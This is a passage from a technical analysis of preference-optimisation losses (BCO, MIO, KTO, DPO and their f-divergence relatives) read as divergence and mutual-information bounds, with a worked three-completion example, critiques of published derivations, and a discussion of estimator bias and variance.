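The constant is the midpoint between the critic's averages over D+ and D-, δ = ½(E over D+ of [T] + E over D- of [T]), and training estimates it with a moving average over batches. Like KLDO, the loss needs labelled completions but no pairs. Haldar and colleagues show that the loss's minimum is ln 4 − 2 JS(D+, D-) and that the best critic is log(D+/D-) + δ.

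Before training, the policy equals the reference, so T is zero everywhere and the loss is ln 4 = 1.386. In the example, the minimum loss is 1.386 − 2 × 0.198 = 0.990. With β = 1 and M as the reference, the policy (0.854, 0.122, 0.024) reaches this minimum, as it does for KLDO and DPO. Normalisation shifts its critic by −0.90, as under KLDO. Here δ is also −0.90, so subtracting it cancels the shift and restores the log density ratios that the classifier needs.

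The cancellation is exact here because the example is symmetric. By definition, δ makes T − δ average to zero across D+ and D- combined. To reach the stated minimum, T − δ must equal the log density ratio, which averages to half the difference between KL(D+ ‖ D-) and KL(D- ‖ D+). That average is zero only if the two divergences are equal. With two completions whose probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) under D+ and (0.5, 0.5) under D-, δ misses the required level by 0.07, which raises the minimum loss by only about 0.001. As with KLDO, a single constant cannot in general suit many prompts at once. The loss can therefore reach the stated minimum under idealised conditions, but may otherwise stay above it.

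### MIO: preferred completions against the mixture

Lv and colleagues' loss, mutual information optimisation (MIO), also carries the JS name, but it compares different distributions. Having derived DPO from the Donsker-Varadhan bound, Lv and colleagues replaced that bound with the JS estimator and drew the second set of samples from M instead of D-. The objective to maximise is

−E over D+ of [log(1 + e^(−T))] − E over M of [log(1 + e^T)].

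Since M is half D+ and half D-, the second average splits into two halves. Estimating each average from a single preference pair and flipping the sign gives

L_MIO = log(1 + e^(−T(y⁺))) + ½ log(1 + e^(T(y⁺))) + ½ log(1 + e^(T(y⁻))).

With β = 1, the loss takes the form in which Lv and colleagues first print it:

L_MIO = log(1 + π_ref(y⁺ | x)/π(y⁺ | x)) + ½ log(1 + π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) + ½ log(1 + π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)).

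The preferred completion appears twice, as a sample from D+ and as half of the mixture. The first term pushes its probability up, and the second limits the increase.

Replacing D- with M in the classifier result above gives a best critic of log(D+/M) and a minimum loss of ln 4 − 2 JS(D+, M). Because M is at least half of D+ everywhere, D+/M cannot exceed 2 and the best critic cannot exceed ln 2. In the example, the ratios are 1.71, 1 and 0.29, compared with 6, 1 and 1/6 for BCO.

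| In the three-completion example | BCO | MIO |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions compared | D+ and D- | D+ and M |
| Best classifier scores on y₁, y₂, y₃ | 1.79, 0, −1.79 | 0.54, 0, −1.25 |
| JS divergence between them | 0.198 | 0.053 |
| Largest possible JS divergence | 0.693 | 0.216 |
| Loss before training | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| Minimum loss | 0.990 | 1.279 |
| Best policy, β = 1, reference M | 0.854, 0.122, 0.024 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
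| Probability of y₂ under the best policy, β = 0.1 | 1 in 70 million | 0.12 |

Although BCO is named as a classifier, it estimates the exact mutual information between completion and label, while MIO, despite its name, estimates a substitute. The value 0.053 is the same as the divergence between the true and shuffled completion-label pairs. That divergence is the average of JS(D+, M) and JS(D-, M), which are equal in this symmetric example, and MIO keeps only the preferred half, JS(D+, M). Lv and colleagues describe their estimator as measuring the information between the policy and a model of preferred completions, but both averages in the loss run over completions from the dataset.

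At β = 1, MIO's best policy in the example is D+, because M · (D+/M) = D+, which already sums to one, so normalisation causes no conflict. The same result holds when labellers compare two samples from the reference model, because pooling the winners and losers gives back the reference distribution, making M equal to the reference. MIO then has the same ideal policy as supervised fine-tuning on the preferred completions, which agrees with Lv and colleagues' expectation that the optimal policy will match the preferred distribution.

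A smaller β widens the differences between the losses. At β = 0.1, the BCO and DPO optima give y₂ almost no probability, while the MIO optimum gives it 12%. Under MIO, the best critic value for y₂ is zero, which means no change from the reference, and MIO has no δ to shift that value. The lack of δ explains most of the difference between MIO and BCO, since BCO without δ would leave about 8% on y₂.

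The limit on the critic also gives the loss a stopping point for preferred completions. In most finite datasets, no completion appears with both labels, so the best critic value for every preferred completion is ln 2. The policy should then make each of them 2^(1/β) times as probable as the reference does, which is twice as probable at β = 1 and 1,024 times as probable at β = 0.1. For a 200-token completion, that means raising each token's probability by about 0.3% or 3.5%, respectively. BCO has no corresponding limit, even though its divergence is bounded, because log(D+/D-) is infinite where D- is zero. MIO's critic is also unbounded for dispreferred completions, since log(D+/M) goes to minus infinity where D+ is zero.

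In their experiments, Lv and colleagues average the log-probability over the tokens of each completion to reduce length bias. The limit then applies to the average token, whose probability would have to double to reach it at β = 1. A token's probability cannot double if it starts above one half, so training will often be unable to reach this stopping point.

### KTO and total variation

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) replaces the logarithm in BCO with the bare sigmoid:

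L_KTO = E over D+ of [1 − σ(T − z₀)] + E over D- of [1 − σ(z₀ − T)],

where z₀ = β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). In practice, training estimates z₀ from the batch and sets it to zero if the estimate is negative. Since 1 − σ(z₀ − T) = σ(T − z₀), the loss is one minus the difference between the averages of σ(T − z₀) under D+ and D-. Subtracting ½ from the sigmoid doesn't change that difference, and it puts the values between −½ and ½, the range that the total variation bound requires. The smallest possible loss is therefore 1 − TV(D+, D-), or 0.5 in the example.

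The best critic for total variation depends only on whether the density ratio is above or below 1. It is ½ for completions more common in D+ than in D-, −½ for those less common, and arbitrary for those equally common in both. A completion six times as common in D+ as in D- therefore gets the same value as one that is 1% more common. T − z₀ would have to go to plus or minus infinity for the critic to reach ½ or −½.

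A policy can push T towards minus infinity by making a completion extremely rare, but it can raise T much less. The policy's average of T equals z₀, so T cannot be far above z₀ for a completion that already has most of the probability. In the example with β = 0.1 and M as the reference, no policy brings the KTO loss below about 0.74, although the theorem of Haldar and colleagues gives 0.5. Their proof uses the best critic without showing that a normalised policy can produce it. A policy can raise T further for individual long completions, because each has a tiny probability under the reference, so the theorem describes memorised training data better than it describes this small example.

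The same theorem connects DPO with total variation, stating that the DPO loss is at least −2m · TV(D+, D-) when the critic stays between −m and m. This bound is true but uninformative, because the DPO loss is always positive and the bound is at most zero.

### The general family and its extensions

These losses are cases of one formula. Haldar and colleagues choose an f-divergence and an increasing function g, the link, and define

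L = −E over D+ of [g(T)] + E over D- of [f\*(g(T))].

The link is necessary because the log-ratio critic can be any real number, whereas the bound for a given divergence may accept only certain values. For JS, those values must be below ln 2. The best critic is the T for which g(T) equals f′ of the density ratio. In the table, R is the density ratio between the two distributions that a loss compares. "Shared family" means the general preference loss and two 2026 extensions, f-GRPO and the ranked loss, which use the same links.

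| Loss | Divergence | Link g(T) | Best critic T | Upper limit of the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | Total variation | σ(T − z₀) − ½ | +∞ if R > 1, −∞ if R < 1 | 1 |
| BCO | Twice JS | log 2σ(T − δ) | δ + log R | 2 ln 2 |
| MIO | Twice JS, with R = D+/M | log 2σ(T) | log R, at most ln 2 | 0.432 |
| Shared family | KL | T | 1 + log R | None |
| Shared family | Reverse KL | −e^(−T) | log R | None |
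| Shared family | Pearson χ² | T | 2(R − 1) | None |
| Shared family | Squared Hellinger | 1 − e^(−T) | ½ log R | 2 |
| Shared family | Twice JS | log 2σ(T) | log R | 2 ln 2 |
| Shared family | Total variation | ½σ(T) | +∞ if R > 1, −∞ if R < 1 | 1, of which the link reaches ½ |

The critics share a formula, but their best values differ widely. On y₁, where R is 6, the best value is 0.90 for squared Hellinger, 1.79 for JS and reverse KL, and 10 for Pearson χ². Dividing by β and exponentiating magnifies these differences in the policy. The choice of link matters as well as the choice of divergence, because halving T in the link would double the best critic.

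In the last row, the link ½σ(T) runs from 0 to ½, but the total variation bound requires values from −½ to ½. The loss can therefore reach only half the total variation, 0.25 in the example. Theorems in both 2026 papers instead equate the minimum with the full divergence, up to a constant factor for f-GRPO. The error rescales the loss but doesn't change which policy minimises it. The earlier KTO link, σ(T − z₀) − ½, covers the whole range.

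The two extensions change which completions count as preferred. *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar et al.) applies the family to reinforcement learning, where the feedback is a numerical reward instead of preference pairs. The method samples a group of completions from the current policy and computes their average reward. Completions above the average make up D+ and those below it make up D-, with weights that depend on the reward and correct for how often the policy produces each completion. No completion can be both above and below average, so the two distributions never overlap. Every bounded divergence between them is therefore at its maximum from the first step, and the KL divergence is infinite, so none of these values can measure progress. As the policy improves, the average rises, and completions that used to count as good can fall below it. A hybrid version, f-HAL, adds the ordinary preference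 loss with an adjustable weight.

The ranked loss of Haldar, Xing and Song uses an ordered list of k completions. The completion at rank i counts as preferred with weight proportional to k − i, and is paired with a lower-ranked, dispreferred completion at rank j with weight proportional to j − i. With five completions, the preferred distribution D+ gives ranks one to five probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the dispreferred distribution D- gives them 0, 0.04, 0.13, 0.29 and 0.54. Under these weights, the density ratio D+/D- never falls as utility rises, so the best critic preserves the ranking. With k = 2, the loss reduces to the ordinary preference loss.

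### JS divergences that involve the policy

Two other groups of methods use JS and other f-divergences for a different purpose. f-DPO generalises DPO by replacing the KL penalty that keeps the policy near the reference with another f-divergence. If the policy π maximises the average reward minus β · D_f(π ‖ π_ref), the reward equals β f′(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, wherever π is positive. For JS, the first term is β ln[2π/(π + π_ref)], which cannot exceed β ln 2 however probable the completion is. The loss still compares the two completions through the Bradley-Terry model. The JS divergence here is between the policy and the reference, and the method does not estimate one between D+ and D-.

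In the other group, the policy approximates a target distribution. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, start from a target p that they can evaluate up to a constant, such as the reference model reweighted by an exponentiated reward. Their method, f-DPG, samples from the policy and follows the gradient

∇D_f(π ‖ p) = E over π of [f′(π/p) ∇log π].

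Minimising an f-divergence between the policy π and the target p resembles reinforcement learning with −f′(π/p) as the reward. For JS, that reward is ln(1 + p/π) − ln 2, so a completion to which the target assigns zero probability gets −ln 2 instead of the unbounded penalty it would get under reverse KL.

The divergence in f-DPG falls during training and would reach zero if the policy matched the target, whereas the one that BCO and KTO estimate stays fixed. On thirteen tasks, Go and colleagues found no divergence that was best throughout, though JS often gave a good balance between matching the target and keeping outputs diverse. Training with JS frequently reached a lower forward KL than training with forward KL itself. These results concern how a limited model approaches a target it may be unable to match, and they do not directly support BCO or MIO.

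## Whether DPO maximises a mutual information

Xiao et al. and Lv et al. both describe DPO as maximising mutual information, but they mean different quantities. Xiao et al. mean the information between a completion and its label, and they derive DPO from the InfoNCE bound. Lv et al. mean the information between the policy and a "chosen" model that generates the preferred completions, and they derive DPO from the DV bound. Both derivations end in the same formula. That formula gives a lower bound on a mutual information, but not on either of the two they name. Training on a fixed dataset cannot change the information it bounds.

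### InfoNCE and its log K limit

InfoNCE comes from contrastive predictive coding, a 2018 method for learning representations by van den Oord, Li and Vinyals. The critic has to pick out one sample from P among K − 1 samples from Q. With y₁ from P and the others from Q, the bound is

KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ E log [ exp(T(y₁)) / ( (1/K) Σ exp(T(yᵢ)) ) ],

where the sum runs over all K candidates, including y₁. Since exp(T(y₁)) is itself one of the terms in the sum, the fraction cannot exceed K, and the bound cannot exceed log K. If the divergence is larger than that, no critic can make the bound tight.

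As with MINE, applying this to true and shuffled pairs gives a bound on mutual information. Poole and colleagues gave the first proof that InfoNCE is a lower bound on mutual information, since the original argument relied on an approximation. They also note that estimating a large mutual information accurately requires a large batch.

With K = 2, the right-hand side simplifies to ln 2 + E log σ(T(y₁) − T(y₂)). If y₁ is the preferred completion and y₂ the dispreferred one, this is ln 2 minus the DPO loss.

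### How the two derivations reach the DPO loss

Xiao and colleagues start from I(Y; C | X), the mutual information between a completion and its binary label given the prompt. InfoNCE bounds it if the true samples are completions with their own labels and the false samples pair completions with labels at random. Xiao and colleagues use the preferred completion with label 1 as the true sample and the dispreferred completion with label 0 as the false one. This gives the loss that RLHF uses to fit its reward model if the critic is unrestricted, or the DPO loss if it is the log-ratio critic.

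Lv and colleagues assume that a model π_chosen writes the preferred completions and a model π_rejection the dispreferred ones, so these models correspond to D+ and D-. Their stated aim is to raise the policy's mutual information with π_chosen and lower its mutual information with π_rejection. They write the DV bound for the first of these, with the average of exp(T) over preferred completions inside the logarithm. They then add the average of exp(T) over dispreferred completions to it, which can only lower the bound. Estimating every average from one preference pair gives

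log [ exp(T(y⁺)) / ( exp(T(y⁺)) + exp(T(y⁻)) ) ] = log σ(T(y⁺) − T(y⁻)),

and the log-ratio critic again turns this into DPO.

The sigmoid depends on having the preferred completion in the denominator. The plain DV bound between D+ and D- has only dispreferred completions there, and with one pair its second term is log exp(T(y⁻)) = T(y⁻). The estimate is then T(y⁺) − T(y⁻), which a policy could raise without limit by making the dispreferred completion less likely. The preferred completion in the denominator must also be the same one as in the numerator, because with a second, independent one the estimate would again have no upper limit.

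The bound has a true sample compete against itself and one false sample, which is InfoNCE with K = 2, so Xiao and colleagues' name for it is the accurate one. Lv and colleagues label these estimators "DV / InfoNCE" in an appendix. They also cite a log K limit for MINE, although that limit belongs to InfoNCE and the DV bound has none. The distinction affects their case against DPO because they attribute the DV bound's high variance to DPO, whereas Poole and colleagues found that InfoNCE has low variance and high bias.

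### What the DPO loss bounds

The DV bound can still justify the DPO loss if applied to pairs of completions instead of single completions. Suppose the two completions in a pair are independent given the prompt. Let P be the distribution of pairs with the first completion from D+ and the second from D-, and let Q be the distribution of pairs with both completions from D-. The second completion has the same distribution under P and Q, so KL(P ‖ Q) = KL(D+ ‖ D-).

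Now take log 2σ(T(y₁) − T(y₂)) as the critic for a pair. Under Q, swapping the two completions changes nothing, and σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, so σ(T(y₁) − T(y₂)) averages exactly ½. The exponentiated critic therefore averages 1, and the logarithm in the DV bound is zero. What remains is

ln 2 − L_DPO ≤ KL(D+ ‖ D-).

The argument works for every prompt separately, so it also holds on average over prompts.

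In the three-completion example, the lowest possible DPO loss is 0.364, so the bound is at most 0.693 − 0.364 = 0.329 nats. It cannot be tight because the true divergence, 0.896 nats, is above the bound's limit of ln 2. Comparing each preferred completion with two dispreferred ones instead of one would raise the best bound to 0.479. As the number of dispreferred completions grows, the denominator approaches the average in the DV bound, and the best value approaches 0.896.

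The figure of 0.329 contradicts Xiao and colleagues' interpretation, because a lower bound cannot exceed the quantity it bounds, and the information between completion and label in this example is only 0.198 nats. The inequality that Xiao and colleagues print avoids this contradiction only because it omits the log K term. Without that term, the right-hand side is never positive, so the inequality holds for any mutual information and gives no information about its size.

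The excess comes from the false samples. If completions and labels were drawn independently, the completions would come from M, but the dispreferred completions in the data come from D-. A preferred completion is easier to tell from a dispreferred one than from a random one. If the false samples in the example came from M, the best InfoNCE bound with K = 2 would be 0.101 nats, which is below 0.198.

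Another problem is that the critic ignores the label. If both labels were represented and the false samples were properly shuffled, completions would have distribution M in both the true and false samples, and a critic that depends only on the completion could not distinguish them. The log-ratio critic can distinguish them here because every true sample is preferred and every false one is dispreferred.

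Xiao and colleagues' best defence is that their derivation draws the false completion from the reference model, independently of the label. This is the right way to sample when the reference model wrote both completions in each pair, because its distribution is then M. The dataset doesn't meet this assumption, though, because a labeller picked the dispreferred completion for being worse. Training with fresh, unlabelled samples from the reference model would meet it. The loss would then bound KL(D+ ‖ M), which equals the mutual information in the example only because the example is symmetric.

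There is a mutual information that the DPO loss does bound. Shuffle the two completions in each pair, and let S record which position holds the preferred one. DPO is then a logistic classifier that guesses S from the pair, and its loss is the classifier's cross-entropy. S is a fair coin flip with ln 2 nats of uncertainty, so

ln 2 − L_DPO ≤ I(S; Y₁, Y₂ | X).

This version does not require the completions to be independent, and the best critic in the example makes it tight, at 0.329 nats. The two kinds of information can differ widely. When a fixed utility ranks two samples from one model, the pair determines which completion wins, so the order information is the full ln 2, or 0.693 nats, while the information between a single completion and its label is only 0.193 nats. DPO's loss therefore concerns the information between a pair and its order, while BCO's concerns the information between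 a single completion and its label.

### Whether training can change the target

The dataset fixes the order information before training starts, just as it fixes KL(D+ ‖ D-) and I(Y; C | X), so lowering the DPO loss only tightens the bound.

A mutual information needs a joint distribution of two random variables. If the policy and the chosen model each answer the same prompt separately, their answers are independent given that prompt, so their mutual information given the prompt is zero whatever the policy does. In that case DPO cannot increase it, even though Lv and colleagues write the policy as one of the two arguments of their mutual information.

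An appendix to the preprint instead defines a joint sample as a prompt with a preferred completion, and a product sample as the same prompt with a completion from M. The policy generates neither completion. Lv and colleagues derive log(D+/M) as the best critic for this setup, so their bound estimates KL(D+ ‖ M), which is 0.198 nats in the example and does not depend on the policy. Their bound also subtracts ln 2 because they enlarge the denominator. Since KL(D+ ‖ M) is at most ln 2, the result cannot exceed zero.

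Lv and colleagues posted the paper in June 2025 and revised it in October. In the version they submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they no longer define the two kinds of sample or derive the best critic. They also write the general objective as a maximum over the critic's parameters, whereas the preprint maximised over the policy's parameters. In 2026 the work appeared at another conference, ICML, as *The Secret Engine Behind RLHF*. Its abstract still presents RLHF and DPO as mutual-information maximisation through the DV bound.

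A theorem in the ICLR submission is evidence against the submission's own interpretation. According to the theorem, if the reference model gives a completion zero probability, the gradient of the DV objective does nothing to make that completion more likely. Lv and colleagues use this to explain why RLHF struggles to teach a model answers that it never produces. But in their proof for a critic that is a separate network, every term of the gradient vanishes because the critic does not depend on the policy, whatever probability the reference gives the completion. With a separate critic, the DV objective therefore gives the policy no gradient at all.

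The theorem's second case, a log-ratio critic, does use the zero probability, which under the paper's assumptions means that the completion never appears in the data. Raising the probability of such a completion lowers the log-probabilities of all other completions of that prompt by the same amount. With a single prompt, this leaves the DV bound exactly unchanged, because adding a constant to the critic does not affect the bound. This does not hold in general for several prompts, because the constant would have to be the same for all of them.

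No language model gives any text a probability of exactly zero, so Lv and colleagues also prove that the gradient shrinks in proportion to the policy's probability for the completion. They blame the DV estimator, but the same calculation gives a similar limit for MIO, their Jensen-Shannon alternative. When a completion is absent from the data, raising its score affects the MIO loss only by lowering the log-probabilities of the others, and the gradient is at most β times the completion's probability. The starvation they describe comes from training on a fixed dataset that lacks the completion. They also apply this explanation to dispreferred completions, but it cannot explain what happens to those because they appear in the data.

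A better defence of the mutual-information interpretation uses the policy's scores. Let Δ be the difference between the log-ratio critic's values for the two shuffled completions. The DPO classifier uses only Δ, so ln 2 − L_DPO is also a lower bound on I(S; Δ), the information that the scores carry about which completion won. This quantity does depend on the policy. It is zero before training, when the policy equals the reference and Δ is always zero, and it can rise as far as the order information. In this sense, DPO training does increase a mutual information.

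However, this mutual information is a poor description of what training achieves because, unlike the DPO loss, it does not depend on the scale or sign of the scores. In the example, a critic with values 0.01, 0 and −0.01 already gives the full 0.329 nats, although the policy has barely moved. A critic with values −1, 0 and 1 gives the same amount, although its policy favours the worst completion.

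Even the tightest bound does not guarantee that the policy prefers the better completion, because the critic measures change relative to the reference. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies when DPO's derivation from RLHF holds, and gives the failure condition δ_ref ≤ −Δr\*/β. In the notation of DPO's derivation, Δr\* is the true reward gap and δ_ref is the reference's log-odds for the preferred completion over the dispreferred one. Under this condition, DPO can minimise its loss while the policy still favours the dispreferred completion. Suppose the reference in the example gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.95. With β = 1, the best DPO policy is (0.23, 0.15, 0.61). The bound is at its maximum of 0.329, but y₃, the completion labellers like least, is still the most probable.

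Lv and colleagues also aim to lower the policy's mutual information with the rejected model, but their estimate of it is a lower bound, which can fall without the information falling. At the DPO optimum in the example, this estimate is −1.46 nats after adding back ln 2, although mutual information is never negative. For one pair, their estimates for the chosen and rejected models are log σ(Δ) and log σ(−Δ), where Δ is now the preferred completion's score minus the dispreferred one's, so one rises when the other falls. This need not hold for averages over pairs. If the best critic's values are doubled, returning them to their original size raises both averages.

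### The factor in Lv and colleagues' critic

Lv and colleagues' interpretation calls for a critic that compares the policy with the chosen model, log(π/π_chosen), while DPO compares the policy with the reference. To connect the two, Lv and colleagues assume that the chosen model is π_ref · exp(αr)/Z, a version of the reference reweighted by a reward r with strength α. For r they substitute DPO's own formula, β[log(π/π_ref) + log Z]. The result is

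log(π/π_chosen) = (1 − αβ) · [log(π/π_ref) + log Z].

They conclude that the two critics are proportional, so that one can stand in for the other.

The constant of proportionality is zero when α = 1/β, which is the most natural case. The policy that solves the RLHF objective, π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, is then the same distribution as the chosen model, so the logarithm of their ratio is zero for every completion. When α is above 1/β, the constant of proportionality is negative and the critic ranks completions backwards. The derivation also uses the symbol Z for two normalising constants, one for exp(αr) and one for exp(r/β), which generally agree only when α = 1/β. Keeping them separate would add a term that depends only on the prompt, which DPO ignores, but would not remove the constant of proportionality.

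Dispreferred completions need another assumption. Lv and colleagues give log(π/π_rejection) the same factor, which would be right only if the rejected model reweighted the reference in the same way as the chosen one. If it reweighted the reference in the opposite way, with exp(−αr), the factor would be 1 + αβ. The critics for the two completions in a pair would then be on different scales, and their difference would not reduce to the DPO loss.

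The simplest repair is to drop the derivation and set the critic to β log(π/π_ref) directly, as Xiao and colleagues do. A variational bound holds for any critic, so this is allowed, and the factor never arises. However, the chosen model then no longer appears in the critic and is only the source of the preferred completions. Nothing then supports the idea that the bound measures information between that model and the policy.

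### What normalisation allows

The policy's probabilities must sum to one for every prompt, so a log-ratio critic can often match a bound's best critic only up to a shift. This shift matters only if it changes the loss.

Poole and colleagues show that an optimal InfoNCE critic stays optimal when any function of the variable that all the candidates share, here the prompt, is added to it. Adding a different constant to the critic for each prompt therefore does not change the DPO loss. The KLDO and BCO losses stay the same only if the constant is the same for the whole dataset, and the InfoPO and MIO losses change with any added constant.

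A policy can still lower the critic for every completion in the data at once by moving probability to text outside the data. The table shows the effect. Each policy starts at the minimum of its own loss in the three-completion example, with β = 1 and M as the reference, and then moves 90% of its probability to unseen text. In the last column, every prompt in the dataset is like the example, and the policy makes this move on half of them.

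| Loss | Constant it ignores | At the minimum | After the move on all prompts | After the move on half the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | One per prompt | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| KLDO | One for the dataset | −0.896 | −0.896 | −0.342 |
| BCO | One for the dataset, through δ | 0.990 | 0.990 | 1.201 |
| InfoPO | None | 1.454 | 3.314 | 2.384 |
| MIO | None | 1.279 | 2.325 | 1.802 |

The DPO loss ignores a constant, which makes a tight bound easier to reach. DPO can attain its best value on every prompt, with any reference that gives the completions some probability. But the loss also cannot prevent the policy from drifting by that constant. After the move, the probability of the preferred completion y₁ has fallen from 0.85 to 0.085 under DPO, and the loss has not changed. The two policies are equally good by the mutual-information measure, although the second puts nine-tenths of its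 probability on text that no labeller saw.

### The claimed derivation of the RLHF objective

Lv and colleagues also claim that the same DV bound yields the second stage of RLHF, which trains the policy against the reward model. They replace the critic with log(π/π_chosen) and take the average inside the logarithm over samples from the policy. They then move the logarithm inside the average, which replaces log E[π/π_chosen] with E[log(π/π_chosen)], the KL divergence from the policy to the chosen model. Their final formula is the average critic minus KL(π ‖ π_ref).

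The first difficulty is that the completions inside the logarithm come from the policy here, whereas for DPO they came from the dataset. If they came from the chosen model, as the original DV expression requires, the average of π/π_chosen would be 1, its logarithm would be zero, and there would be no KL penalty.

After the logarithm is moved inside the average, the expression is also no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and subtracting the smaller quantity makes the expression larger. Poole and colleagues object to this kind of step because it puts an upper bound on a lower bound, and the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

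Lv and colleagues give σ²/(2μ²) as an upper bound on the error, which they call the Jensen gap, where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of π/π_chosen under the policy. But this expression is only the leading term of a Taylor series, and the gap can exceed it. In the example, with D+ as the chosen model and the DPO optimum (0.854, 0.122, 0.024) as the policy, the expression gives 0.042 nats, while the gap is 0.082 nats.

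They add that the gap shrinks when the policy stays near the reference, and offer this as an explanation for the clipping in PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm commonly used in RLHF. But the gap vanishes when the policy equals the chosen model, not the reference. With M as the reference, an untrained policy has a gap of 0.298 nats, more than three times that of the DPO optimum. In any case, PPO's clipping limits the ratio between the updated policy and the one that generated the current batch, which is usually not the reference model.

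The last step replaces the chosen model in the KL term with the reference, and the two are different distributions whenever the reward has any effect. The average critic does not match RLHF either, since Lv and colleagues take it over preferred completions, while RLHF averages the reward over the policy's own samples. If one keeps log(π/π_chosen) as the critic throughout, their expression after the Jensen step becomes

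−KL(π_chosen ‖ π) − KL(π ‖ π_chosen).

In the derivation's favour, the best policy is the chosen model with or without the Jensen step, and when α = 1/β this policy also solves the RLHF objective. But the expression is never positive, and it rises as the policy moves closer to a fixed target.

At α = 1/β, the first step of DPO's derivation rewrites the RLHF objective exactly as −β · KL(π ‖ π_chosen) plus a constant, with no mutual information involved. The second stage of RLHF therefore does optimise a quantity that depends on the policy. Training reduces the divergence from the policy to π_chosen, a reweighted reference.

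## Estimating the surrogates from sampled completions

The formulas so far contain exact averages over D+ and D-. Training replaces each with an average over a few dozen completions, so the resulting estimate of the surrogate can be wrong on average (bias) and can fluctuate from batch to batch (variance). The size of each error depends on the surrogate and on which model generated the completions.

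### From a batch to a loss

A training step starts with a batch of prompts and rated completions; Haldar and colleagues use a batch size of 32. The policy and the reference each score every completion by summing the log-probabilities of its tokens. Subtracting the reference's score from the policy's gives the log-ratio, and multiplying that by β gives the critic's value. Suppose a 200-token completion scores −240 under the policy and −250 under the reference. Its log-ratio is 10, so at β = 0.1 the critic's value is 1. Because the reference is frozen, one pass over the dataset is enough to compute all the reference scores.

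The last step is to average each loss's terms over the batch. KLDO also takes the logarithm of the average of exp(T) over the dispreferred completions.

The per-token averaging that Lv and colleagues use reduces the log-ratio of 10 to 0.05. The variational bounds still apply, because they hold for any critic, but the relation between critic and policy changes. With summed scores and β = 1, a critic value of 0.5 means that the completion has become e^0.5 = 1.65 times as probable, whatever its length. With averaged scores, the same value means that a ten-token completion has become e^5 = 148 times as probable, and a 200-token completion e^100 times. The best policy found earlier for MIO, which is D+ at β = 1 when M is the reference, therefore applies to summed scores, not to the averaged scores that Lv and colleagues used in training.

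Averaging over tokens also makes the estimates less noisy. If every token of a 200-token completion becomes 5% more probable, the summed log-ratio is 9.8 and the averaged one is 0.049, so averaging keeps exponentials of the critic close to 1. However, it also shrinks the differences between good and bad completions.

### Bias from the logarithm

KLDO uses the logarithm of an average over all dispreferred completions, but a batch contains only a few of them. Because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that the batch version of this term is too small on average. The Donsker-Varadhan (DV) bound subtracts the term, so the resulting estimate is too large on average. Poole and colleagues point out that a sampled DV estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound.

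This calculation uses the best critic from the three-completion example, with values 1.79, 0 and −1.79, and the exact average over D+, so all the error comes from the dispreferred sample. The last column gives the average weight that the gradient of the logarithmic term puts on each completion.

| Dispreferred completions in the batch | Average DV estimate | Average gradient weight on y₁, y₂, y₃ |
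|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.51 | 0.18, 0.41, 0.41 |
| 32 | 0.94 | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 |
| All of D- | 0.896 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |

With one dispreferred completion, the estimate is twice the true divergence. The logarithm then cancels the exponential, so the loss pushes down every dispreferred completion equally hard, regardless of its critic score. Using 32 dispreferred completions removes most of the bias, at least for distributions that overlap as much as these.

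Haldar and colleagues reduce the gradient's bias by dividing by a moving average of exp(T) over past batches instead of the current batch's average. Belghazi and colleagues had introduced this correction for MINE as a heuristic. Poole and colleagues justified it by showing that the corrected gradient is that of the tangent-line bound behind NWJ, with the moving average as the tangent point a. That bound contains only plain averages, so the batch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the bound's gradient as long as a doesn't depend on the current batch. KLDO with the correction is therefore close to an NWJ loss with an adjustable level.

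The moving average lags behind the policy, which causes a smaller error. Every exp(T) equals 1 at the start of training, and in the example the mean of exp(T) under D- falls to 0.407 by the end, so an average over past batches tends to be too high. If it is 20% too high, the push against dispreferred completions is a sixth too weak and the bound is loose by about 0.016 nats.

InfoPO and MIO need no such correction because their losses are plain averages. BCO's loss also consists of plain averages once δ is fixed, but BCO estimates δ with a moving average. Haldar and colleagues' printed formula for that estimate sums the critic's values over a batch without dividing by the batch size. This is presumably a slip, because taken literally it would make δ 16 times too large for a batch of 32 completions.

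A plain average is unbiased only if the critic hasn't already been trained on the same completions. During the first pass through a dataset, the loss on each new batch is a fair estimate for the current policy, which hasn't yet been trained on that batch. From the second pass onwards, the loss is too low and the divergence calculated from it is too high. Lv and colleagues train for one pass, but Haldar and colleagues for five.

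### Variance and the number of samples

Exponentials also make the estimate noisy. In the example, the exponential of the best critic takes the values 6, 1 and 1/6 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 under D-. Its mean is 1 and its variance is 2.92. An average over 64 dispreferred completions therefore has a standard error of √(2.92/64) = 0.21, nearly a quarter of the divergence of 0.896 nats.

Jiaming Song and Stefano Ermon proved in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that this noise grows exponentially with the divergence. Let r = P/Q be the density ratio, which is the exponentiated best critic. Its mean square under Q is

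E over Q of [r²] = E over P of [r] ≥ exp(E over P of [log r]) = exp(KL(P ‖ Q)).

The equality holds because multiplying Q by r gives P, and the inequality is Jensen's again. Since r has mean 1 under Q, the average of r over n samples from Q has a variance of at least (e^KL − 1)/n. The NWJ estimate has at least this variance for any n, and the DV estimate does in the limit of large n. To keep the variance steady as the divergence grows, the number of samples must therefore grow in proportion to e^KL, which is about 485 million at 20 nats.

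The true variance can be much larger than this minimum. For two unit-variance Gaussians whose means are μ apart, the KL is μ²/2 and the variance of r is e^(μ²) − 1, so the exponent is twice the KL. The table gives true values and standard errors for estimates from 64 preferred and 64 dispreferred samples, using each surrogate's best critic.

| Quantity | Three-completion example | Gaussians with μ = 4 |
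|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, by the NWJ bound | 0.896 ± 0.26 | 8 ± 373 |
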